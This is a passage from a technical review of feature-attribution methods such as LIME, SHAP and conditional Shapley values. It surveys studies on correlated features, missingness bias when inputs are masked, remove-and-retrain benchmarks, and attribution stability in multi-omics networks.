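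They also used real datasets with up to 14 features, where they could rank the estimators but not measure their distance from the truth. They scored each estimator by the mean squared error between its estimated coalition values and the model's actual output. For a model that predicts the age of abalone (a shellfish) from seven body measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, the error was 8.67 when assuming independent features and 1.17 for the best estimators. On census data with 14 features, the error was 0.041 when assuming independence and 0.026 for the best estimator. But that estimator took more than 35 days of processor time, and several surrogate regressions ran out of memory because their training set would have had 491 million rows. One surrogate neural network had an error of 0.085, so modeling the dependence between features poorly was less accurate than ignoring it.

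TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial tables, can reduce this computation because it makes predictions for each coalition without further training. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested it on the hardest of the 8-feature simulations, which combines curved effects with interactions. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, it was more accurate than the generative estimators but less accurate than estimators that assumed roughly the right distribution. On models with abrupt steps, tree-based regressions were slightly better than TabPFN but much slower. Olsen and Christensen tested only small numbers of features so that they could use every coalition. In this work, too, the neural network is the estimator, and the model it explains in the simulation is a sum of smooth curves and interactions.

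### Recovering the effects built into the data

Many users want to learn how the world works rather than how a model does. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that applied SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, such as that a feature has a positive effect on customers' behaviour. Their simulations therefore treat the effects that generated the data as the correct attributions.

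In the main simulation, a linear rule approves or rejects 5,000 loan applicants using ten features. Credit score depends on several other credit features, and married applicants are more likely to have a cosigner. Ragodos and colleagues trained a neural network with 100 hidden units, which classified 86% of test cases correctly. They checked whether each LIME and SHAP score had the same sign as the true effect, whether the scores ranked the features in the right order, and how many of the features with the largest true effects were among those with the top scores. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures, and SHAP's signs and rankings were no better than those of random numbers.

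Much of SHAP's failure comes from comparing its scores with coefficients. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its mean. One simulated applicant had no late payments, compared with an average of about 12, so this feature got a large positive score, which is a sensible account of his prediction even though late payments reduce the chance of approval. For a feature with a symmetric distribution, even perfect SHAP scores have the same sign as the coefficient only half the time. LIME has an advantage in this test because its coefficients are slopes, especially as Ragodos and colleagues turned off its default binning of features.

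However, the target does not explain everything. The same applicant received a negative score for being married, even though marriage truly helps and the distance from the mean is positive for married applicants.

Dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean gives an estimate of the feature's coefficient. This raised the average rank correlation with the true order from near 0 to about 0.6, although the signs for marriage and cosigner became less accurate. The division can also magnify small errors. If a feature is 0.02 from its mean, an error of 0.01 in the score becomes an error of 0.5 in the coefficient. Ragodos and colleagues used these normalised scores in the experiments that follow.

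To isolate the role of correlation, Ragodos and colleagues generated the data again with independent features and trained a new network. Both methods ranked the features better, and LIME's rank correlation rose by about 0.2. LIME also picked out the top one, two or three features well, which it had rarely or never done with dependent features. When cosigner depended on marriage, both methods almost never gave marriage the right sign. Part of the improvement in ranking may arise because, with dependent features, the researchers counted indirect effects as part of a feature's true effect, whereas marginal Shapley values exclude them. This difference cannot explain the wrong sign, because being married helps an applicant both directly and through the cosigner.

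Ragodos and colleagues also compared networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99, where the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one. All three measures improved as the AUC rose, but neither method recovered all the effects even at 0.99. A network can classify almost every applicant correctly and still respond to the features differently from the rule that produced the data.

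They also generated 100 datasets with 3 to 100 independent features, linear rules and no noise. Both methods got worse as the number of features grew. Beyond 20 features, SHAP gave the right sign less than half the time on average, and LIME was generally close to half. SHAP's result again follows partly from the test's design, because these scores were not normalised. LIME's result is more informative, since correlation cannot be the cause. But the datasets ranged from 100 to 10,000 cases, and the design does not distinguish errors in what the networks learned from errors in the explanations.

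### Attempts to improve recovery

Ragodos and colleagues tried several remedies on the version with independent features, using networks with an AUC of about 0.99:

- For LIME, they increased the number of altered copies from 1,000 to 10,000 and the kernel width from about 2.4 to 10,000, which improved the rankings and some of the signs. So wide a kernel makes sense for a linear rule, which is the same everywhere, but it would erase the local detail of a curved model.
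- Averaging 100 LIME runs with different random seeds improved all three measures.
- A network with 2 hidden units had almost the same AUC as one with 100, and its explanations were closer to the truth on several measures.
- Averaging over ten networks improved LIME's signs and rankings but made no significant difference to SHAP. Averaging SHAP and LIME together did not help.

Ragodos and colleagues combined the successful steps on real home-loan data, treating a published logistic regression as the truth. The signs of SHAP's scores improved for all but two of the 12 features, and LIME's rankings also improved. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the regression might be wrong. They still advise against using either method to confirm a claim about data, and recommend both only for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means.

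*The Attribution Impossibility* also supports averaging over models. In its simulations with 20 Gaussian features, SHAP rankings from single models became less stable as correlation increased, while rankings averaged over models stayed stable. In another test, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. However, stability is easier to achieve than accuracy, because rankings can be stable but wrong when the models share a mistake.

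LIME has also outperformed SHAP on models other than neural networks. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested explanations of decision trees on small logical problems with added noise and correlation. LIME was among the least affected methods, but it gave too much weight to irrelevant features. No method matched the true importances on average.

### Signals planted in images

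Researchers can test explanations with thousands of inputs if they do not require exact Shapley values. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 artificial images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 inputs each. Every image contains a tetromino, a shape made of four squares, on a noisy background. The tetromino's form depends on the class, and the pixels it covers count as the correct attribution.

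In one version, smoothing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. A background pixel contains no information about the class by itself, but a network can use it to estimate the noise in a nearby pixel of the shape and subtract it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Suppose pixel x₁ is signal plus noise, pixel x₂ is the same noise alone, and signal and noise are independent standard normal variables. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the pixels are 3 and 2, the marginal scores are 3 and −2, and the conditional scores are 1.25 and −0.25. Both rules give the background pixel a nonzero score, which the benchmark counts as an error even though the model uses the pixel.

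This kind of test is therefore better suited to locating a tumour than to auditing a network. *Feature salience* (2026) tries to separate the two purposes with watermarked images. It compares networks that had learned to rely on a watermark, or to subtract it, with cases where the watermark was new to the network or merely conspicuous. It concludes that attributions depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. If that holds for LIME and SHAP, a benchmark whose planted signal is also the most visible object in the image would overstate their accuracy.

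## Tests on trained networks when parts of the input are hidden

When LIME or KernelSHAP hides part of an input, the network's output can change for two reasons. The network may have lost information it relied on, or the altered input may be so unlike the training data that the network reacts to the alteration itself. Both methods attribute the whole change to the hidden features.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when its inputs are unfamiliar. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image), and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks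 trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

The main experiments on this problem date from 2018 to 2022, and their networks are small by today's standards.

### Four fillings for one patch

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Suppose LIME hides the superpixel that covers the dog's snout. The outputs in this table are invented to show how the choice of what fills the hidden area can affect the result. The network gives the original photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog".

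| Filling | What happens to the snout | Output | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | Disappears, but a sharp-edged grey shape appears | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The patch's mean colour | Loses its shape but keeps its overall colour | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Blur | Loses its detail, but a dark smudge marks the nose | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Generated image | Gives way to a new snout that fits the rest of the head | 0.88 | 0.02 |

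The snout looks essential when it is replaced with grey but irrelevant when it is replaced with generated content, because the generator can paint another snout based on the rest of the dog. Generated filling applies the conditional rule to images. The small drop correctly shows that the snout adds little information to the other patches, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the snout.

A fixed colour can also make an important feature look unimportant. If the dog's nose is black and the software fills hidden patches with black, the copy is almost identical to the original and the nose gets almost no credit. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) lists the choice of this reference value and the way people display the scores among the sources of misinterpretation.

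### Hidden patches in photographs

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues hid a patch from the transformer by dropping its token. They hid a patch from ResNet-50 by painting it black.

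One test photograph showed a flatworm, which both networks recognised. After Jain and colleagues hid some patches of the image, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were hidden. The transformer still classified it as a flatworm in two of the three cases and as a sea slug in the other.

The same pattern appeared across 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least conspicuous patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main reason for the changes. Jain and colleagues then used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check whether the new predictions were related to the original ones. By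 the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original, while the transformer's were still related.

LIME usually hides more than a quarter of an image. If it gives each of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid an even chance of being hidden, the average copy of the image has 98 hidden patches, with a standard deviation of 7. Almost no copy would have as few as 49 hidden patches, a quarter of the total, so LIME would fit its linear model almost entirely to outputs from the range in which ResNet-50's predictions have little to do with the photograph.

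Jain and colleagues got very similar results when they filled the hidden parts with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but it removes less information, since they could still roughly recognise fully blurred images. Very large patches also reduced the bias. Superpixels did not remove it, as hiding 50 superpixels in images with more than 130 still disrupted ResNet-50.

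The two networks differed in both their architecture and how their patches were hidden, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. This harmed its performance much less than ResNet-50's, though more than dropping the tokens did. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from its architecture.

They also tried a task closer to what a user might want, hiding the people in 21,634 photographs and checking whether the networks still listed the same other objects. Hiding a person changed ResNet-50's list more often than the transformer's. If hiding a rider made the "bicycle" label vanish, a user might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the rider to recognise the bicycle.

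### What this does to LIME's explanations

If the filling affects the outputs, it can also affect the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies per image, using eight filling colours, and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would, even though the network and the photograph stayed the same. This variation adds to LIME's variation between random seeds. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour.

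To test correctness, Jain and colleagues hid the patches with the highest LIME scores and counted how many predictions changed. A good explanation should change them faster than a poor one. They used four explanations for each network:

- its own LIME explanation
- the LIME explanation of a network with the same architecture but a different random seed
- the LIME explanation of the other architecture
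- a random ranking of the patches

On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Hiding almost any patches changes ResNet-50's predictions, so good and bad rankings get similar results on this test, and the result does not prove that LIME's ranking is random.

On the transformer, its own explanation worked best, followed by the explanation from the network with a different seed. The ResNet-50 explanation and the random ranking had little effect. This is good evidence that LIME found something specific to the transformer. However, the test hid patches the same way LIME did, so it would favour LIME's scores even if dropping tokens introduced a bias of its own.

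### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called remove-and-retrain to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because these networks were trained on images with replaced pixels, a fall in their accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones did not. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and percentage, on three image collections.

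They tested three methods based on a network's derivatives: raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. When the network was retrained after pixels were removed, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Two other methods, one that averages the squares of many noisy gradient maps and one that takes their variance, did far better than chance.

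Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied their test to DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP that passes scores backwards through a network. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation performed just as poorly, while several methods that produce smoother maps did much better.

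This result could mean that DeepSHAP picked the wrong pixels, or that it picked the pixels the original network used but their neighbours contained the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. This limitation matters most for images, the kind of data on which people use the test, because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

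Hooker and colleagues showed another difficulty with a small simulation. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained a signal. All 16 also contained shared noise about ten times as strong as the signal. They then ranked the 12 features without a signal as the most important, which they considered the worst possible ranking. When they removed features in this order from a trained linear model, its accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after removing features, its accuracy held until they reached the four features with the signal.

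The best linear model for these data gives nonzero weights to the other 12 features because it uses them to subtract the shared noise. They are suppressors, like the background pixels in the planted-shape images. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only the retrained models gave the right result, but the original model did depend on these features, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer subtract the noise without them. Retraining therefore tests which features contain information about the label that is unavailable elsewhere. It does not test which features a particular network uses, which is what an auditor may want to know.

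Retraining can also introduce clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes every pixel of a bird, for instance, the network could still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test and in a related one called ROAD. This fits an earlier result from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, in which smoothing alone raised the score of one attribution method's maps to the level of slightly better methods, although smoothing adds no information about the network. The same bias may have put DeepSHAP at a disadvantage, because its attribution scores are scattered.

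### Hidden words

Language networks have the same problem when software hides part of a sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the usual account of the problem is incomplete. If a particular network's output changes when a word is hidden, hiding the word is unambiguously the cause. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output may depend instead on the random starting weights and the training settings.

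Their example is BERT, a language network from 2018, fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. To hide a word, the software replaces it with a special mask token. The word's score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask. But the mask never occurred in the sentiment data, so those data did not determine the network's output for it. If two training runs both give "decent" a 0.6 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.2 and the other 0.7, the word scores +0.4 in the first run and −0.1 in the second.

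Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words in BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. They trained ten networks of each kind on two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They hid the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens by each method and measured how far accuracy fell. The mask token worked well, as did a setting that keeps hidden tokens from affecting the others. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the best method did, and replacing their internal representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more.

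The method that fills the gaps with words generated by a language model and averages the predictions often gave the worst results, although it sounds the most realistic. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, but this interpretation is doubtful for generated words. If the software hides "dreadful" and the language model supplies "wonderful", the new sentence is natural, but the original label is wrong for it.

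They also compared LIME with a random search on five datasets, using about 1,000 runs of the network for each explanation. The random search tries many sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the measure being tested. This gives it an advantage over LIME, which fits a general linear model. On sufficiency, the confidence the network loses when only the selected words are kept (lower is better), the random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. On comprehensiveness, the confidence lost when the selected words are removed (higher is better), LIME won 7 of 10. A user who wants the few words that preserve a prediction would usually do better with a random search than with LIME, for the same amount of computation.

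*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines how replacement words affect Shapley values. A BERT network classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score "plot", the software compares sentences that contain it with sentences in which another word replaces it. The network gave "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.51 for "negative", compared with 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief". Because the replacement word "practice" itself influenced the prediction, this pair contributes −0.48 to the score of "plot", although Lu's reference ranking lists "plot" as the second strongest reason for the negative verdict.

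Random and conditional replacements both led to some words in this review being misranked. Lu's remedy multiplies the output for the copy without the word by a number between 0 and 1. This number is higher when the network is less certain how to classify the replacement word on its own. In tests with BERT on five text datasets, the adjusted scores did better than the unadjusted ones on measures such as sufficiency. Random replacements also did better than conditional ones on three of the datasets.

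The adjustment can assign a contribution to a word that has no effect, and these measures do not detect this. Suppose the output is 0.8 whether or not a word is replaced. If the multiplier is 0.5, the word's contribution is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of zero. The adjusted scores therefore violate the dummy axiom, and they no longer add up to the prediction. Lu's measures also replace words with padding, so unfamiliar inputs may influence the evaluation too. Lu tried to limit this by replacing no more than half of the words.

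### Shapley values on and off the data manifold

Marginal Shapley values are calculated by combining features from different cases, which can produce combinations that hardly ever occur in the data, even when only two features are correlated. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tests how such combinations affect explanations. It calls marginal values "off-manifold" and conditional values "on-manifold".

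One test used 10,000 generated cases with 20 features. In a normal case, all the features lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In an outlier, the first five features lie near one of these values and the rest lie near the other. A trained isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the first five features. Marginal values failed for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often.

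This happens because half of the background cases have features near 0 and half have features near 1, so about half of the mixed inputs combine the two. Such a mixture is by definition an outlier, so the explanation method creates new outliers when explaining an existing one. The test is extreme because the model is designed to detect unusual combinations. A network that predicts a price or a diagnosis may react less strongly.

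A second test used a neural network that predicts from eight measurements whether an abalone is older or younger than the median. Frye and colleagues averaged each feature's scores over the dataset, which should show how much of the network's accuracy that feature accounts for. Under the marginal rule, one measurement had a large negative average, which would mean the network does better without it. All the conditional averages were positive. Several of the measurements are closely correlated weights and lengths, so the marginal rule evaluated the network on many abalone with impossible proportions.

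Developers can also build models deliberately so that explanations based on unrealistic inputs conceal what the models rely on.

### Learning the conditional value function

To compute conditional values for larger inputs, Frye and colleagues developed two methods. One uses a VAE with an additional encoder that receives only the features in the coalition. Training pushes this masked encoder to produce the same latent variables z as the ordinary encoder does from the complete input. The estimated distribution of complete inputs x′, given the kept features x_S, is then

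p̂(x′ | x_S) = ∫ p(x′ | z) r(z | x_S) dz

where r is the masked encoder and p is the decoder. To evaluate a coalition, the software draws inputs from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs.

The other method is the single-surrogate approach that Olsen and colleagues later included in their comparison. It trains a network g to minimise the average of

[ f(x) − g(x_S) ]²

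over many cases and coalitions. Frye and colleagues used the same squared error to evaluate both methods:

| Data | Marginal rule | VAE | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach zero, because part of an input does not fully determine the output. For the drug data, which have ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The surrogate eliminated about 97% of the avoidable error and the VAE about half. The surrogate also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But the same VAE can be used for any model of the same data, whereas each model needs its own surrogate.

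The table shows how far marginal values are from conditional averages on real data, and how well a second network can learn the conditional averages. The errors do not show that marginal values are wrong, because the conditional average minimises expected squared error by definition.

The digits are the only inputs in this group with hundreds of features. Frye and colleagues explained a network that classified 98% of them correctly. The conditional scores traced the pen strokes and a few informative gaps, while the marginal scores were spread faintly over the whole area. On the marginal rule's mixed images, the network made sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels came from the original digit. Smaller coalitions, which make up most of the Shapley average, therefore added little useful information. The clear picture of the strokes is still weak evidence of which pixels this network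 uses, because conditional scores also credit pixels that don't affect its output.

An accurate network can still behave erratically on unrealistic inputs. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used autoencoders to estimate which small changes keep an image realistic. They measured what fraction of an attribution's length lies along those changes. For 1,024-pixel images of digits that vary in 10 realistic ways, a random attribution would have a fraction of about √(10/1024), or 0.1. Gradient-based attributions had higher fractions, but much of each attribution still pointed towards unrealistic images.

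When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the fraction fell for all the attribution methods, although the larger images contained no new information. Standard training also made the networks' gradients less realistic as the networks fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP, but their results suggest that a network's response to unrealistic changes becomes a bigger concern as the number of pixels grows.

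### Infidelity and sensitivity

Researchers also compare explanations by two general measures, infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity measures how badly the scores φ predict the effect of altering the input. If δ is the alteration, it is the average of

[ Σ φᵢδᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − δ) ) ]²

over many random alterations. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both.

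Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, compared LIME, GradientSHAP, Shapley value sampling and two gradient-related methods on a neural network. The study also measured predictive power with a score called determination, for which higher is better. All the methods worked best when the features were nearly uncorrelated, and determination fell considerably as correlation rose. Adding irrelevant features had little effect. On the first of the test datasets, the averages over 100 repeats were as follows:

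| Method | Determination | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.0035 | 2.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.183 | 0.0037 | 21,809 |
| LIME | 0.107 | 0.0025 | 922 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.223 | 0.0028 | 142 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.0040 | 7.5 |

LIME had the best infidelity and the worst determination, while DeepLIFT had the worst infidelity and the best determination. LIME's low infidelity is expected because its regression minimises a similar error. A network's odd behaviour on inputs with hidden parts can affect the explanation and the measure in the same way, so low infidelity does not rule out the problem that Jain and colleagues found.

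The three methods with very high sensitivity all rely on random sampling, so some of their apparent sensitivity may be variation between runs. The other two methods give the same result every time. For GradientSHAP, the standard deviation over the 100 repeats was about twice the average, so a few extreme results probably account for much of that average.

### Training with masks, dropping patches and generating fillings

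One response to these findings is to train networks on partly hidden inputs, so that such inputs resemble the training data. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. When they later hid patches, its predictions changed much less than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. The test that had failed on the ordinary network now distinguished the new network's LIME explanation from a random one.

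Hase and colleagues did something similar for text, training on each example and a copy with most of its words hidden. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on text with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. The way they hid the words also hardly mattered any more. Yet the explanations often scored worse, with comprehensiveness falling by up to 24 points for the random search. They argue that the earlier scores were misleadingly good, because inputs unlike the training data can more easily push an ordinary network's confidence towards 0 or 1.

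Masked training works well for a developer who does it before releasing a network. It is less useful to an auditor, because retraining an existing network produces a different one. It also brings back the dispute over correlated features, because an ideal network trained this way would make the best possible prediction from the visible inputs, and so follow the conditional rule.

Dropping tokens lets users explain the original transformer without retraining it, since Jain and colleagues found that a transformer they had trained with missing patches behaved much like the original. The method requires a network that accepts a variable number of tokens, which ruled out the convolutional networks in their study. It also removes only whole patches, so to hide an irregular superpixel they had to drop every token it touched, which removed more of the image than the superpixel covered.

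Generative infilling works with any architecture, because the network always receives a complete input. Lu found that BERT gave better replacement words after further training on the datasets in question, and the resulting Shapley values scored significantly better on the faithfulness measures. For images, *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, which is trained against a second network that detects fakes so that it learns to produce realistic images. The network generates the reference image used to explain why a classifier chose one class over another. In a remove-and-retrain test, these references did better than all-zero ones and than averaging over references from the data. That test has the weaknesses already described, but the result agrees with Lu's.

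Using a generator to fill in the hidden region adds a second model, whose errors enter the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.9 for a tumour, and the software hides the patch that contains it. A generator trained mostly on healthy lungs fills the patch with healthy tissue, so the output falls to 0.1 and the patch gets a score of 0.8. Another generator responds to signs of disease elsewhere in the scan and fills in a tumour half of the time, so the average output is 0.5 and the patch gets a score of only 0.4. The classifier is the same in both cases, and a radiologist who sees only the final scores cannot tell which generator produced them.

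## Applied studies on data from several sources

When an explanation method hides part of an image, it can use the rest of the image to estimate what belongs there. With multi-view data, it may have to replace a whole brain scan using only a questionnaire or a list of gene measurements. It is also hard to measure how much each view contributed to a prediction, because the views differ in size and share information.

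Biologists face this problem with multi-omics data, which are measurements of several families of molecules, such as proteins and lipids (fats), in the same samples. Vo and Le (2026), in *Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics*, describe SHAP and LIME as popular ways to explain deep networks in this field. They warn that correlated features and differences between training runs can affect attributions, and say researchers should check for this before drawing biological or clinical conclusions. They also note that most studies focus on accuracy, not robustness. In cancer research, Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, list the very large number of measurements and the complex dependence between them as challenges.

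### One signal in two views

Suppose view A has 99 columns, view B has one, and all 100 columns are exact copies of one signal. The signal has a mean of 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained, and the model's output equals the signal. The conditional rule splits the credit equally among the copies, so each column scores 0.01. The total score is 0.99 for view A and 0.01 for view B.

If the two views are the players instead, whichever joins first adds 1, so A and B get 0.5 each. View B contains the whole signal in both calculations, but its score of 0.01 depends only on the number of columns in A and would fall to 0.001 if a laboratory added 900 more copies to A.

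The marginal scores depend on how the network combines the columns. These three networks give identical outputs on all real data:

| Network | Marginal, A and B | Conditional, summed by view | Conditional, views as players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages all 100 columns | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Averages each view, then averages the two results | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |
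| Reads only view B | 0, 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first two networks resemble two common designs for real multi-view networks, so an engineer's choice between them can decide which view looks important.

The Owen value from game theory is a compromise that keeps the columns as players but makes each view join as a block, in random order. Here it gives B's column 0.5 and each of A's columns about 0.005, so the totals match those for the two views. But a chart of single columns would now put B's column far ahead of 99 others that contain exactly the same information.

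An even split between the views is also ambiguous. Two views would get 0.5 each if either could produce the whole output alone, or if each supplied a separate half of it. The coalition values distinguish these cases, because each view alone is worth 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Two views have only four coalitions and three have eight, so a researcher can publish all the values. A hospital deciding whether it needs both a scan and a blood test would learn more from those values than from the Shapley scores.

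### Inputs from two different people

The marginal rule can pair one person's scan with another person's genes. Suppose a coalition contains all of a male patient's scan and the background data are half female. Half of the altered inputs then combine his scan with a woman's genes. The scan and the genes each look realistic, so checking them separately would miss the mismatch. A network that had learned to compare them could still respond strongly to it.

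Fixed reference values cause a different difficulty, because zero can mean different things in different types of data. In a table of which genes a bacterium carries, a row of zeros describes a bacterium with none of them. In standardised protein measurements, zero is the average level. SHAP scores would therefore compare the input with an extreme case in the gene data and a typical case in the protein data. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (Sardar, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mismatch in research on antibiotic resistance. Features from genome sequencing are numerous and mostly zero, whereas the mass spectra used to identify bacteria are dense, continuous signals. The paper concludes that each type of data needs its own encoder.

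The conditional rule avoids combining views from different people, but it requires a model of how the views relate. That model can learn only from samples with both views, and there are often very few of these. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses one influenza dataset with 4,896 proteins, 138 metabolites (small molecules that cells make or use) and 60 samples. A Gaussian estimator would have to estimate 675,648 covariances between the proteins and metabolites alone.

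### Which molecules reveal an infection

Claborne and colleagues tested how far SHAP's rankings depend on a multi-view network's design and random starting weights. Their two datasets came from experiments in which other researchers infected human lung cells with influenza and measured the cells' molecules at six time points over the next day or two.

| | H1N1 dataset | H7N9 dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
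| Proteins | 4,896 | 3,722 |
| Lipids | 491 | 496 |
| Metabolites | 138 | 80 |
| Samples | 60 | 120 |
| Task | infected or not | uninfected or one of three virus strains |

Each view passes through its own small network with two hidden layers, which compresses it into a short list of numbers. The model then combines these lists by mean fusion, which averages them position by position, or by concatenation, which joins them end to end. A final hidden layer turns the result into a prediction. Claborne and colleagues scored the molecules with DeepExplainer, the software for DeepSHAP. Their results therefore do not measure the sampling error of KernelSHAP or LIME, and DeepSHAP does not build coalitions from the data of two different samples.

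In the first experiment, they used only the proteins and metabolites from the H1N1 dataset. They added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolites, trained ten networks at each noise level, and compared the rankings of the real molecules with those obtained without noise. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to molecules near the top of the rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

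Agreement was generally high but fell steadily with added noise. In a joint ranking of both views, the leading metabolites also moved down the list, even though they were still just as informative about the infection. The only change was that their view now contained many meaningless features. A more complex network published by Lee and van der Schaar showed the same decline in agreement.

The cause may lie in the network as much as in SHAP. Claborne and colleagues suggest that more noise columns give a network more chances to use one by mistake. With 60 samples and 4,000 columns of pure noise, the column most closely related to infection would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.5 with it by chance. If a network has learned to use such a column, a faithful explanation should give the column credit.

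They then tried to protect the rankings by enlarging the metabolite network as its input grew and shrinking the protein network. The result depended on the protein network's initial size:

- With hidden layers of 128 units, the adjustment made the rankings much more stable, but the networks became less accurate on test data. Some of the protein networks may have become too small to learn what they needed.
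- With hidden layers of 512 units, the networks whose layers stayed the same size had the more stable rankings.

Claborne and colleagues hoped to find a rule for choosing layer sizes that would make comparisons between views fair, but these results do not provide one.

### The same design, trained again

Rankings also changed when the design and data stayed the same. Claborne and colleagues used every training sample at each step, so the only randomness came from the starting weights and from dropout, which switches off random units during training. Of the 351 molecules, they examined the eight with the best average ranks and the eight with the worst. The best usually stayed in the upper part of the list, but their ranks varied from the top 1% to near the middle. Some molecules that normally ranked very low occasionally came close to the top, so a researcher who trained only one network might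 have followed up on the wrong molecule.

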